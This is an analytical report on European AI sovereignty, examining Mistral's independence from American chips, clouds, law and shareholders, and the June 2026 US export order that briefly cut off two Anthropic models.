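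Technological independence is the ability to keep using and changing a technology without the consent of a foreign company or government. Sellers and officials usually call it sovereignty, a word they use for at least five different things. A hypothetical hospital in Lyon that uses an AI model to summarise patients' records illustrates them. The first is where the data is stored, which could be on machines in France. The second is whose law applies, because a US court may still be able to demand the records if an American company runs those machines. The third is who owns the operator, since a French company could belong to American shareholders, who choose its management. The fourth is whether the operator can switch the model off. Customers abroad lost access to two of Anthropic's models this way in June 2026, after a US order. The fifth is the ability to build a better model, which the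 hospital will eventually want even if nobody can switch off its current copy, and which only a developer with researchers and chips can provide.

### How Mistral and officials define it

When it announced its share sale in September, Mistral AI defined sovereign AI as control over four things: data that stays inside the customer's organisation, models the customer can control and adapt, private and predictable compute, and working systems the customer can fully control and audit. This definition covers the customer's relationship with Mistral, but not Mistral's own suppliers, its shareholders or the courts that can give it orders. An American company could therefore meet it by installing an open-weight model on a customer's machines.

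Mistral also calls itself the only company building everything from open-weight models to the data centres they run on. Techzine's *Mistral raises 3 billion, Samsung leads round* points out that Google does this too, with its open-weight Gemma models, but that Europe has no equivalent to Mistral. Mistral therefore differs from Google mainly in who owns it and where it is legally based, which Mistral's definition leaves out.

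*France's Mistral raises €3B for AI with an accent on sovereignty* (Lunden, 2026) describes Mistral as a hedge against losing access to American models, but calls much of its claim "notional". Lunden notes that Mistral writes of supporting customers' "transformation", which is not the same as running their important systems. That doubt is fair for many of the 125 enterprise customers, but less so for BNP Paribas, which already runs Mistral's models in-house for thousands of staff.

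The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets a stricter test, which officials wrote for buying cloud services for EU institutions. In April 2026 the Commission used it to award €180 million of business to four providers, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). Officials group their questions under eight objectives and give each provider a level on each one, from SEAL-0, where companies outside the EU have exclusive control, to SEAL-4, where the EU has complete control and no critical foreign dependencies. A provider's overall level is its lowest on any objective. The Commission then ranks the providers that reach the required level by a weighted score:

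score = sum over the eight objectives of (points scored ÷ points available) × weight

A provider that scored zero on its supply chain and full marks on everything else would get 80%. If its supply chain were rated SEAL-0, for example because a foreign government controlled a supplier, its overall level would be SEAL-0 too. The Commission would then reject the bid despite its high score, because it required at least SEAL-2.

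| Sense of independence | In Mistral's definition | Closest Commission objective and its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where data is stored | Data inside the organisation | Data and AI, 10% |
| Whose law applies | Absent | Legal and jurisdictional, 10% |
| Who owns the supplier | Absent | Strategic, 15% |
| Who can switch the service off | Private compute, controllable systems | Operational, 15% |
| Who can build the next version | Models the customer can adapt | Technology, 15%, and supply chain, 20% |

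Security and environmental sustainability make up the other 15%. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* concedes that the top level, SEAL-4, is out of reach for now. It says SEAL-4 "is not today relevant" because Europe depends on others for chips and hardware, and suggests relaxing it temporarily so that the scale can better separate providers that are exposed to a hostile takeover from those that are not.

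In January 2026, a non-profit association launched the Digital Resilience Index, a French scheme for businesses, at the economics ministry. In Caisse des Dépôts' *À l'heure de l'action en faveur d'une souveraineté numérique française et européenne* (2026), the index's founders call sovereignty a legitimate political goal but argue that companies first need to know whether they can keep operating. A company assesses its own critical systems on eight "pillars". The risks include a supplier that raises prices, changes a contract on its own or uses a "killswitch". Including price is useful because a customer that cannot afford to renew loses the service, just as it would if a government cut it off.

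Olivier Sichel, who heads the Caisse des Dépôts, is the association's honorary president. He cited the index in August when he endorsed Mistral's cloud in Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). He said there that Europe must innovate "without relying on foreign actors," but Mistral's cloud does rely on them, including for its chips. He gave Mistral no score, and his institution is one of its customers, so his endorsement is not an assessment.

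### Chips and data centres

Mensch told the Assemblée nationale in May that Europe could "obviously not" compete in AI without depending on suppliers from elsewhere. He has been more candid about this than his company has been in its marketing.

Mistral's data centres run on chips from Nvidia, an American company that also owns shares in Mistral. The Decoder put the number of chips at the site south of Paris at 18,000 when Mistral launched its cloud, although the bank loan of March 2026 covered only 13,800. The US government can require a licence to export such chips and can refuse to grant one. Nvidia could also withhold spare parts and updates to the software its chips need. If deliveries stopped, Mistral's expansion would suffer immediately, but chips already installed would keep working, so existing customers might notice nothing for months or even years.

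In January 2025, the United States put Z.ai on the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to a company. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai lost access to Nvidia's chips as a result and trained its model GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips instead. A developer can therefore survive losing access to Nvidia's chips, but Z.ai had a domestic chipmaker to turn to. Europe has no company that makes comparable AI processors in large numbers, and Nvidia's main rival, AMD, is also American.

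Mistral's two industrial backers, ASML and Samsung, offer limited help towards technological independence. ASML supplies machines to chipmakers but makes no chips itself. Samsung makes memory, which Mensch listed among the parts in short supply, and Lunden thinks it may provide equipment as well as money. That could ease the memory shortage while leaving Mistral just as dependent on Nvidia's processors.

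Mistral has more alternatives for buildings. Mensch explained that it buys servers and connects them but relies on partners for the buildings, transformers and cooling. One partner is Digital Realty, an American company that hosts some of Mistral's machines on its campus south of Paris, according to MSP Channel's *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*. Another may be Campus IA, a site of about 1.5 gigawatts planned at Fouju, south-east of Paris, with money from Abu Dhabi's fund MGX. Mistral has taken a very small stake and expects to rent part of the site, while large cloud companies rent another part. Mensch said that Mistral had to accept foreign capital for projects of this size because no European investor could provide enough money.

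An American landlord could decline to renew a lease, or the US government could forbid the landlord to serve Mistral. A government ban might cut Mistral off within days, though the building and its power supply would still be in France, where Mistral could go to court. Mistral also spreads the risk over several sites. It often builds clusters of about 40 megawatts, has a 25-megawatt cluster in Sweden and plans an 80-megawatt one in France for 2027. If it lost one landlord, it would lose part of its capacity and probably spend months moving machines.

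### Sales through American clouds

Mistral wrote in August that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres or "cloud environments". These two arrangements offer very different protection. Mistral has sold its models through Microsoft's cloud since 2024 and also sells through Google's. Mensch estimates that Europe imports 80% of its digital services from the largest cloud companies. Selling where customers already have accounts saves Mistral a great deal of effort, but those customers then use its models under another company's contract.

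Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) cover sales through cloud companies and resellers. If Mistral's agreement with the partner ends, the customer's right to use the product ends automatically. The customer then has seven days to destroy every copy on its own machines, including customised versions. Mistral promises six months' notice when it discontinues a product itself, but no such notice period applies to the automatic ending.

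Suppose a German insurer buys a closed Mistral model through an American cloud company and spends a year adapting it to its claims files. If the US government ordered the cloud company to stop dealing with Mistral, the insurer would lose its licence to the adapted model, even if the model ran on the insurer's own servers in Munich. The insurer could try to negotiate a new contract directly with Mistral, which would have every reason to agree, but until they signed one, its access would be less secure than that of a company that had downloaded a free model. This is among the fastest ways an American decision could hurt Mistral's customers, and a customer can largely avoid it by buying from Mistral directly or choosing an open-weight model.

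### What open weights secure

A developer cannot recall model weights that someone else has downloaded. The model can run without contacting the developer, and standard open-source licences do not expire. Downloaded weights are therefore a customer's strongest protection against anyone switching the model off, wherever the developer is based.

Mistral tested this in August, when it began hosting another developer's model for the first time, according to Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first*. It chose GLM-5.2, which then ranked first among open models and third among all available models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Tom's Hardware says GLM-5.2 ranked so high partly because an Anthropic model had been switched off.

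Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, as NVIDIA notes, which lets anyone run, change and resell it. Neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government can withdraw it from Mistral. The US government's listing of Z.ai restricts sales to the company but does not stop a French company from running models it has already published. Customers do not depend on Mistral for GLM-5.2 either. EUrouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts, lists seven other hosts for the model, including France's Scaleway. If one host raised its price or shut down, a customer could move to another and keep the same model.

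However, Z.ai soon made a better model. According to Mistral AI's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), Mistral listed GLM-5.2 on 6 August and marked it as deprecated 54 days later, on 29 September, telling customers to use GLM-5.3 for new work. Anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 could continue to use it. Even GLM-5.3 was far behind Anthropic's best model.

If Z.ai stopped publishing its weights, Mistral could keep serving the last open version but would have to improve it alone. Mistral serves GLM-5.2 without modifications, so its customers also receive whatever biases Z.ai trained into it. Mensch warned the National Assembly in May that importing models means depending on choices made by others, "the United States and China in particular", but three months later Mistral was importing a Chinese model. That was reasonable for customers who wanted the best open model, and it shows that Mistral can offer independence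 from a supplier without building the model itself, although it does not help Europe build the next one.

The Commission's description of SEAL-2 fits a downloaded model well. After a break with the foreign supplier, the service continues but gets no more updates or security patches. How long users can tolerate this depends on the task. A model that sorts incoming post may be good enough for years, while one that searches software for security flaws may be inadequate within months, because attackers will be using newer models.

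Running open-weight models also takes hardware. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each. Four of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with roughly 190 gigabytes of memory apiece, could barely hold them, and running the model takes additional memory. Smaller models such as Mistral Small 4 need less, but a customer that wants a large model must own or rent expensive American chips.

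### Data location and the CLOUD Act

Since August, Mistral has let customers choose whether inference takes place in Europe or the United States. Choosing a region costs 10% more than the standard price, according to Mistral AI's *Regional inference*. Customers who don't choose a region get a global service, for which Mistral promises no location.

The European option keeps the main content of a request in Europe, but it has limits. Mistral may handle account settings, access keys, billing and usage statistics outside the region, and it allows for "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors elsewhere. Its ready-made features for agents and stored files do not work with the regional service, so a customer that wants an agent with this guarantee has to build more of it itself. These limits are ordinary for a cloud service, but they mean that not everything sent to Mistral stays in France.

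In February 2025, Mistral added the United States to the places where it could process personal data on Google's cloud, which had previously been limited to Ireland. *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA and stops notifying of such* (Schneider, 2025) documents the change by comparing versions of Mistral's contract. Mistral also began promising to notify customers only about new or replacement subcontractors, so it no longer had to announce when an existing subcontractor started processing data in another country.

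American law can reach data that never leaves Europe. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, wherever they store it, in response to a valid warrant or other legal order. If Mistral processes a French customer's request on a Google server in Ireland, US investigators can serve the order on Google. A court may also forbid Google from telling the customer, who may then not know that the data was disclosed.

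Encryption protects data only partially. A customer that holds the keys can keep Google from reading stored files, but a model normally has to work on decrypted text, which the machine running it can read. The surest protection is to run the model on the customer's own premises. Under Mistral's terms for such installations, the company has no access to the customer's data, so it could not hand that data over.

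It is unclear how much Mistral still relies on Google. Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, a page in an unofficial directory, lists Google's cloud as the main place where Mistral runs inference, but the entry may predate much of Mistral's own computing capacity. It is also unclear whether a US court could send an order directly to Mistral. The company is French, but it sells and runs inference in the United States, which may give American courts some authority over it.

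Mistral's head of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, said at the May hearing that a cloud should count as sovereign only if no foreign entity controls the company and the data it stores is never subject to American jurisdiction. Any Mistral service that stores customers' data with Google fails that strict standard. It would probably not pass SEAL-3 either, since the Commission expects providers at that level to guarantee that foreign law cannot apply. heise online's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* calls this part of the scheme a direct response to the CLOUD Act. Legal independence counts for only 10% of the score, however, which the Commission explains by saying that its tenders already contain other legal safeguards.

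### Shareholders

No American investor appears to control Mistral. Mensch told the National Assembly that venture capital funds, evidently meaning American ones, held less than 30% of the company. He said he would have been delighted to take European money, but none was on offer. In the September share sale, the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures and Nvidia invested more, and funds managed by BlackRock joined them.

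The two largest recent backers are ASML, which is Dutch, and Samsung, which is South Korean. ASML invested €1.3 billion in September 2025, according to Techzine, and received about 11% of Mistral at the valuation of the time. Samsung led a round in which Mistral sold about 14% in total, so Samsung bought less than that. Control depends more on votes than on share of capital, and Mistral does not appear to have published how its shareholders' votes are divided.

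A minority shareholder cannot switch off a model or demand a customer's files. American investors could decline to buy more shares at the next fundraising, perhaps a year or two away, which would hurt Mistral. Part of Mistral's future profit will also go to the United States. Mensch regards this as a cost because he wants the proceeds of European AI to pay for research in Europe. But Mistral's day-to-day independence depends far more on Nvidia's role as a supplier than on its shares.

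### A ban on new chip sales to Europe

If the United States stopped all sales of AI chips to European companies but left installed chips alone, a bank that runs a Mistral model on its own servers would still be independent in four of the five senses. Its data would stay where it was, under the same laws, Mistral would have the same owners, and nobody would have switched anything off.

Mistral would keep the ability to build the next version for a while. Training Large 4 took 60 days on 3,800 chips, so a run ten times as large would take about five and a half months on 13,800 chips (60 × 10 × 3,800 ÷ 13,800 = 165 days). But that would use every chip at the Paris site, leaving none there for customers or for the experiments that lead to better methods. Mistral has also promised part of its expanded capacity to Microsoft.

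Mistral could therefore probably produce one or two more generations of models, while American developers moved to newer chips every year. It could not meet its capacity goals for 2027 and 2030 unless it found other chips. Customers would first face a shortage, then higher prices, and eventually a widening gap in quality between Mistral's models and American ones. Much would also depend on whether the ban exempted American cloud companies' data centres in Europe. If it did, Europeans who needed more compute would have to rent it from those companies and would lose some of their protection from American law.

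The best reason to think such a ban is unlikely is that Europe could retaliate by restricting exports of ASML's machines, which the world's leading chipmakers need. But the Dutch government would have to impose those restrictions, and ASML itself relies on American parts.

### A US purchase of Mistral

In another scenario, chips continue to arrive but an American company buys Mistral. Mistral's September valuation was about 1.4% of Anthropic's valuation on Anthropic's first day of trading, so Anthropic could in principle have paid with a small issue of new shares. But Mistral's owners could refuse to sell, and the French government can block foreign takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI. Mensch told the National Assembly that buyers do ask and that Mistral refuses because it intends to stay independent and eventually list on a stock exchange. A listing would raise money but could also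 make it easier for a buyer to build up a stake.

Mistral would lose its independent ownership if it were sold to a company under US jurisdiction. Its data centres would still be in France and Sweden, so customers could keep their data in Europe. But if the new parent controlled the data that Mistral hosted, the CLOUD Act would apply to that data, even on machines that no American cloud company had ever owned. European data-protection law restricts transfers of data to US authorities, so Mistral could receive contradictory orders from two governments.

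The new owner could also close the hosted service or obey an American order to cut off foreign customers. Customers running a closed model on their own servers would have only the rights in their contracts. Only those with open weights could be sure of keeping their models, since a sale would not cancel licences that Mistral had already granted. Mistral has published the weights of its best model, Large 4, which would limit the damage. But Large 4 has Mistral's own licence, so its users would need to read the conditions more carefully than users of Small 4.

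A company that bought Mistral would own its future models and could immediately stop publishing their weights. Europe could still build on the models already published, and some of Mistral's researchers might leave to found another company, as Mistral's own founders did. They would need several years and billions of euros to rebuild what Mistral has now, and they would need a new supply of Nvidia's chips.

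## The US order of June 2026 that cut off two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, European customers lost two of Anthropic's models within hours of a US government order. Mensch had been warning for about two years that something like this could happen. Most customers got the more widely available model back after 19 days, but the EU's cybersecurity agency waited until September for the other.

### The order and the shutdown

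Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with strict filters against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted organisations look for software flaws before attackers find them.

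An official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Trump administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay the release. On Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placing both models under export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence to supply them to anyone outside the United States or any foreign national inside it, and faced penalties if it did not comply.

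The letter arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington (11:21 pm in Paris). The order took effect immediately and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could have blocked customers abroad by location, but it had no quick way to identify foreign users in the United States, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and that the government had learned of their report. The official who spoke to Axios said the bypass affected Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that a narrow weakness did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading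 developers. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process for doing so.

The order did not cover Mythos Preview, an older version that Anthropic had given to about 200 organisations, and some of them kept access to it. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, names two American companies that confirmed they still had access, the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

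### How access returned

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, after the government approved them on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

The product was slightly more restrictive when customers regained access. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Anthropic also promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable future models, staff to help test them, and compute for government research, but made no similar promises to European governments.

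ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September. A European Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that the agency had access and was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was 76 days after the first US organisations had regained access. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic by then had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access. It also says that Anthropic had promised the agency Mythos 5 three months earlier, so it is unclear whether ENISA had been using that version when the order came.

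It is also unclear who caused the delay. Anthropic said at the end of June that it was coordinating with the US government on access for international partners, so the government probably had some influence. In the meantime, ENISA had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

### Reactions in Europe

The Commission criticised the order cautiously. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, acknowledged that such models raised serious security concerns but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Foo and Bayer of Reuters. He said the episode showed again why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for that policy, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

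In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) reports that Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined the calls for sovereignty. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, disagreed and said that Europe was better off without these models because they posed security risks. The French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory body on AI, described the order in *Dependence Day?* (2026) as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

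Governments mostly tried to regain access. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted G7 leaders in Evian on 17 June and discussed supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). EU leaders did not intend to confront President Trump over the order, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*. The same week, French and German ministers opened the VivaTech conference in Paris with a joint call for independence from US-controlled technology. They also relaunched a Franco-German forum that will, among other things, list local alternatives to foreign digital services, according to The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From VivaTech 2026* (2026).

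There is less evidence of how European customers reacted. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security and technology sectors, without singling out Europe. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of people using AI. For a multinational bank, that could mean giving colleagues on the same project different models.

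The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quoted researchers who disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, data centre investments and credible trade threats. But a contract with Anthropic would not have prevented the June shutdown, because the company had to obey the US government whatever it had promised its customers. Hosting the model in Europe would not have helped either, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Shamir's article. Trade threats might work better because they pressure the government that gives the order.

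### How much the case proves

With the order, the US government showed that it can remove an American model from European use within hours, without consulting any European authority. The order is not evidence that it would keep a model from Europe for long or cut off every American model at once.

Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, predicted on 19 June that access would return. He wrote that the order also excluded foreign researchers at American laboratories, so keeping it in force would have been like telling Anthropic to stop developing models. American customers had lost access too, which gave the government another reason to settle quickly.

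But those pressures came from how Lutnick wrote the order. If he had barred only customers outside the United States, Anthropic could have blocked them by location and billing address while American users and foreign employees carried on. The government could sustain such an order much longer, because most of the immediate harm would be to foreigners and to Anthropic's sales abroad. The fact that Americans were also cut off is therefore only mildly reassuring.

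Shamir suggests that the government may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were available. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had first asked Anthropic to hold back the release, which supports this reading. Trump's executive order on testing advanced models, signed ten days earlier, was voluntary and gave officials no power to refuse a launch. Even if Europe was not the target, European users lost access, and a future administration could use the same power against them deliberately.

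### What European users could have switched to

Most users of Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days, could have gone back to Opus 4.8 the same night. Their accounts, contracts and programming tools would have kept working. They would have lost some quality on their hardest tasks, and perhaps a long job that an agent was running when access ended.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the closest substitute. Shamir considered it comparable to Fable 5, and the order did not cover it. A company that already had an OpenAI account could have switched within hours, though it would have needed longer to test whether its own software still worked. But GPT-5.5 is also American, so another letter from Lutnick could have cut it off just as quickly.

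Chinese open-weight models offered more protection but were slightly lower in quality. Shamir put open models "only months behind" the American leaders. A customer could have rented Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from a European host almost immediately. Buying the servers to run it in-house would probably have taken longer than the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable.

Anthropic provided some evidence that substitutes could do similar security work. It found that several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 identified in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted to show that the report was not alarming. The test also covered only a few flaws, some of them simple, so it does not show that Kimi K2.7 was as good as Fable 5 in general.

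Switching to Mistral would have meant a larger loss of quality. Mensch wrote that week that "we do not yet own the best language models", and Mistral did not preview Large 4 until October. According to The Next Web, Estonian researchers also ranked Mistral's top model around 47th of 60 at filtering Russian disinformation, which a ministry switching to escape American control would have had to consider.

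| Substitute in June 2026 | Could a US order have removed it? | Main cost of switching from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Lower quality on the hardest tasks |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Testing and adapting software |
| GLM-5.2 on European machines | Not a downloaded copy | Some quality, plus hosting and testing |
| A Mistral model on the customer's own machines | Not an open-weight copy | More quality, plus hardware and testing |

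Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic described it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and early access for partners was meant to give defenders a head start. Europeans still benefited when American partners repaired widely used software. But a partner such as Cisco was unlikely to look for flaws in a Dutch water company's control system, so European organisations with unusual systems had more to lose from the delay.

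A longer order covering every American developer would be far more damaging, and it would leave only the last two rows of the table. The main problem might then be a shortage of computing capacity. If a third of Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion came from abroad, as in 2025, and a third of that came from Europe, Europeans would be spending $9 billion a year on Claude. At Mensch's figure of $20 billion in sales per gigawatt, serving them would take about 450 megawatts, more than twice what Mistral hopes to have by 2027. OpenAI's European customers would need capacity as well. The share for Europe is a guess, and cheaper models would change the estimate, but Mistral clearly could not serve all these customers at once.

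Shamir thought Europe could be less worried for now because its public administrations and critical infrastructure did not yet depend on American models as heavily as on American cloud services. Their dependence on these models will grow as agents take over more routine work.

### Whether customers or money moved to Mistral

Mistral gained attention from the order. Its users had invented a fictional model called "Le Chaton Fat", and the joke spread widely after the shutdown, with fake test results showing it beating OpenAI and Anthropic. Brian Hall, a former marketing executive at Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, joined Mistral that week and thanked "Anthropic and the US government" for making its position so interesting. Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, quotes Mensch calling the cut-off "a validation of what we've been warning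 our customers about". This attention would help Mistral's sales team, but it isn't evidence that any customer signed a contract because of the order.

The contracts that The Next Web listed on 17 June are not good evidence either. They include a five-year agreement to bring AI into France's nuclear operations and a government pledge to give every civil servant an assistant that runs on Mistral's models. Deals that large normally take months to negotiate, and the order was only five days old. The order may have made the deals easier to defend politically.

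Mistral's September share sale is a more plausible effect of the order, but the timing weakens the case. By 17 June the company was reportedly already discussing selling about €3 billion in shares at a €20 billion valuation, and the final terms in September were only slightly better. Unless investors revised their offers in the five days after the shutdown, most of the past year's rise in Mistral's valuation came before it. The order might still have made some investors more willing to complete the deal.

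Mistral's sales figures do not show a rush of new customers. The target its finance chief gave in September was easier to reach than the one Mistral had repeated in May, before the order. A company with a surge in demand would have had good reason to raise its target. Large contracts can take months to produce revenue, so the order's effect may still appear in 2027.

The regional figures also suggest that there was no European surge. Mensch said in May that Europe accounted for about 75% of Mistral's revenue, but Nolan reported in August that around 40% came from the United States and elsewhere outside Europe, which leaves about 60% for Europe. These figures are rounded and may cover different periods, but Europe's share should have risen if the order had brought in many European customers.

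Anthropic does not seem to have lost many customers, since its revenue still grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. It has not published European sales for 2026, so some customers there may have left or spent less without affecting the total much. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce revenue and damage customer relationships, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies have to list such risks whether or not they have lost sales, so the warning is not evidence that European customers left.

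## Whether the revenue gap refutes the claim of independence

Mistral's low revenue makes it unlikely that Europe will have a frontier model of its own in the next few years. But it does not show that European customers will depend on American companies for all their AI, because a weaker model is good enough for much of what they do. Cyber defence is the main exception, since defenders need better models whenever attackers get them.

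### The argument from scale

The case against Mistral's claim has five steps:

1. Staying at the frontier costs tens of billions of dollars a year.
2. Only revenue on the American scale, or backers who expect such revenue later, can pay for that.
3. Mistral has neither.
4. Europe will therefore lack a frontier model of its own.
5. Whoever lacks a frontier model depends on those who have one.

Mensch agrees with more of this than one would expect from his company's marketing. He told the Assemblée nationale in May that Europe had to start investing hundreds of billions of dollars immediately, that in two years it would be too late, and that Mistral's goal of a gigawatt was "still insufficient". Without that investment, he said, France would become "a vassal state". He based this urgency on very rough forecasts. He expected Europe to spend about 1 trillion a year on AI within three or four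 years, but he also expected the data centres Europe would need within five years to generate annual sales of 8 trillion, which is roughly two fifths of the EU's current GDP.

The American companies spend on the scale the argument assumes (1). Anthropic's operating costs were $17.5 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI's were about $23.5 billion. But much of that money pays for answering customers' requests and finding more customers. Developing a model may cost far less. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, would cost about $100 million at the rate Mistral paid for Large 4. Assuming a developer spent ten times as much on experiments as on the final run, one model would cost about $1.1 billion, roughly Mistral's annual research budget. However, no developer has yet taken the overall lead on such a budget. It therefore seems to cost tens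 of billions a year to lead and to serve a very large number of users, but probably much less to follow some way behind.

AI developers can be funded from sources other than AI revenue (2). Google and Meta fund their models from advertising, and a government could pay for one as it pays for fighter jets, without expecting a profit. Europe could afford a publicly funded frontier developer, since spending $50 billion a year would take about a quarter of 1% of the EU's economic output. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that the EU should borrow jointly for some shared investments. However, Europe has not decided to fund such a developer, and its governments have offered nothing close to $50 billion for AI models. In June the French government announced €655 million for AI, which would cover Anthropic's operating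 costs for four days. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) calls the sum derisory.

The claim that Mistral lacks both the revenue and the backers (3) is harder to dispute. Several of its investors have reasons besides profit to support it, but the €3 billion it raised in September would cover Anthropic's operating costs for only 18 days. Anthropic's rapid growth suggests Mistral's position could change quickly, though no government could plan on such a change.

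The conclusion about Europe (4) is less secure, because the steps before it concern only one company. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, writes that Large 4 has made France third in the world for the power of its AI. However, few countries compete, and third is far behind first. Chinese developers are a better counterexample, since some with low sales have built better models than Mistral's. Mensch doubted that Mistral could catch up through distillation, which he said makes models cheaper but does not make up lost time. Europe will probably lack a frontier model for the next few years, although a new method could change that sooner than more money would.

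The last step (5) is the weakest. "Depends" can mean that a customer would work more slowly or less well without a supplier, or that its services would stop. Most Europeans who lost Fable 5 in June depended on it only in the first sense, since they could return to an older Claude model the same night. The argument shows that Mistral offers no independence only if "depends" is meant in the second sense. Even a European frontier model would not end dependence, because it would still run on American chips.

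In some kinds of competition, though, having a worse tool than one's rivals is little better than having none. A software company may lose its contracts to rivals whose better models let them finish projects in half the time, even if its own model works as well as before.

### A substitute that is good enough

The rival argument is that independence requires only a substitute that keeps services running, and that Mistral needs only enough revenue to sustain it. Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, took a similar position in September when he told Landauro and Howcroft of Reuters that Europe needed its own provider "in the game" and that customers had to "maintain access". The European Commission's research centre defines digital sovereignty as the capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain" while staying open to global networks, according to the European Parliamentary Research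 Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). A region could meet that definition without having the best model.

Matt Asay, a former Amazon employee, made the commercial version of this argument in Le Monde Informatique, writing that Mistral would be a bad bet only if the market were just a race for the largest model. According to an analysis in French Tech Journal, companies will use the most expensive models for the hardest planning and cheaper ones for repetitive steps, because most work done by agents does not justify the highest price.

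A substitute must be good enough, and there must be enough machines to run it when many customers switch at once. Mensch expects AI to use about one kilowatt per employee within five years. At that rate, the 200 megawatts Mistral wants by 2027 would serve 200,000 people, as many as it is equipping at HSBC alone. Most office staff use far less computing power today, and customers with their own servers add capacity, but Mistral could not absorb a sudden switch by all of Europe.

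Someone must also keep improving the substitute, and Mistral's sales do not yet pay for that work. At the 50% margin Mensch gave for hosted models, Mistral would need about €2 billion in annual sales to pay for this year's research and development, before paying sales staff. That is twice the January forecast and more than three times what Mistral will probably book in 2026. But tripling sales is much more realistic than the fifty- or eightyfold increase Mistral would need to match the American companies.

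Mistral could reduce the cost by relying more on Chinese open-weight models, which it can host without developing them, but US pressure could make a bank or a ministry reluctant to use them. Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* reports that four days after Mistral opened its platform to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the US government announced that it would ask its partners to choose sides. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) points out that Chinese developers' progress also means that openness alone no longer sets Mistral apart.

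### Office documents

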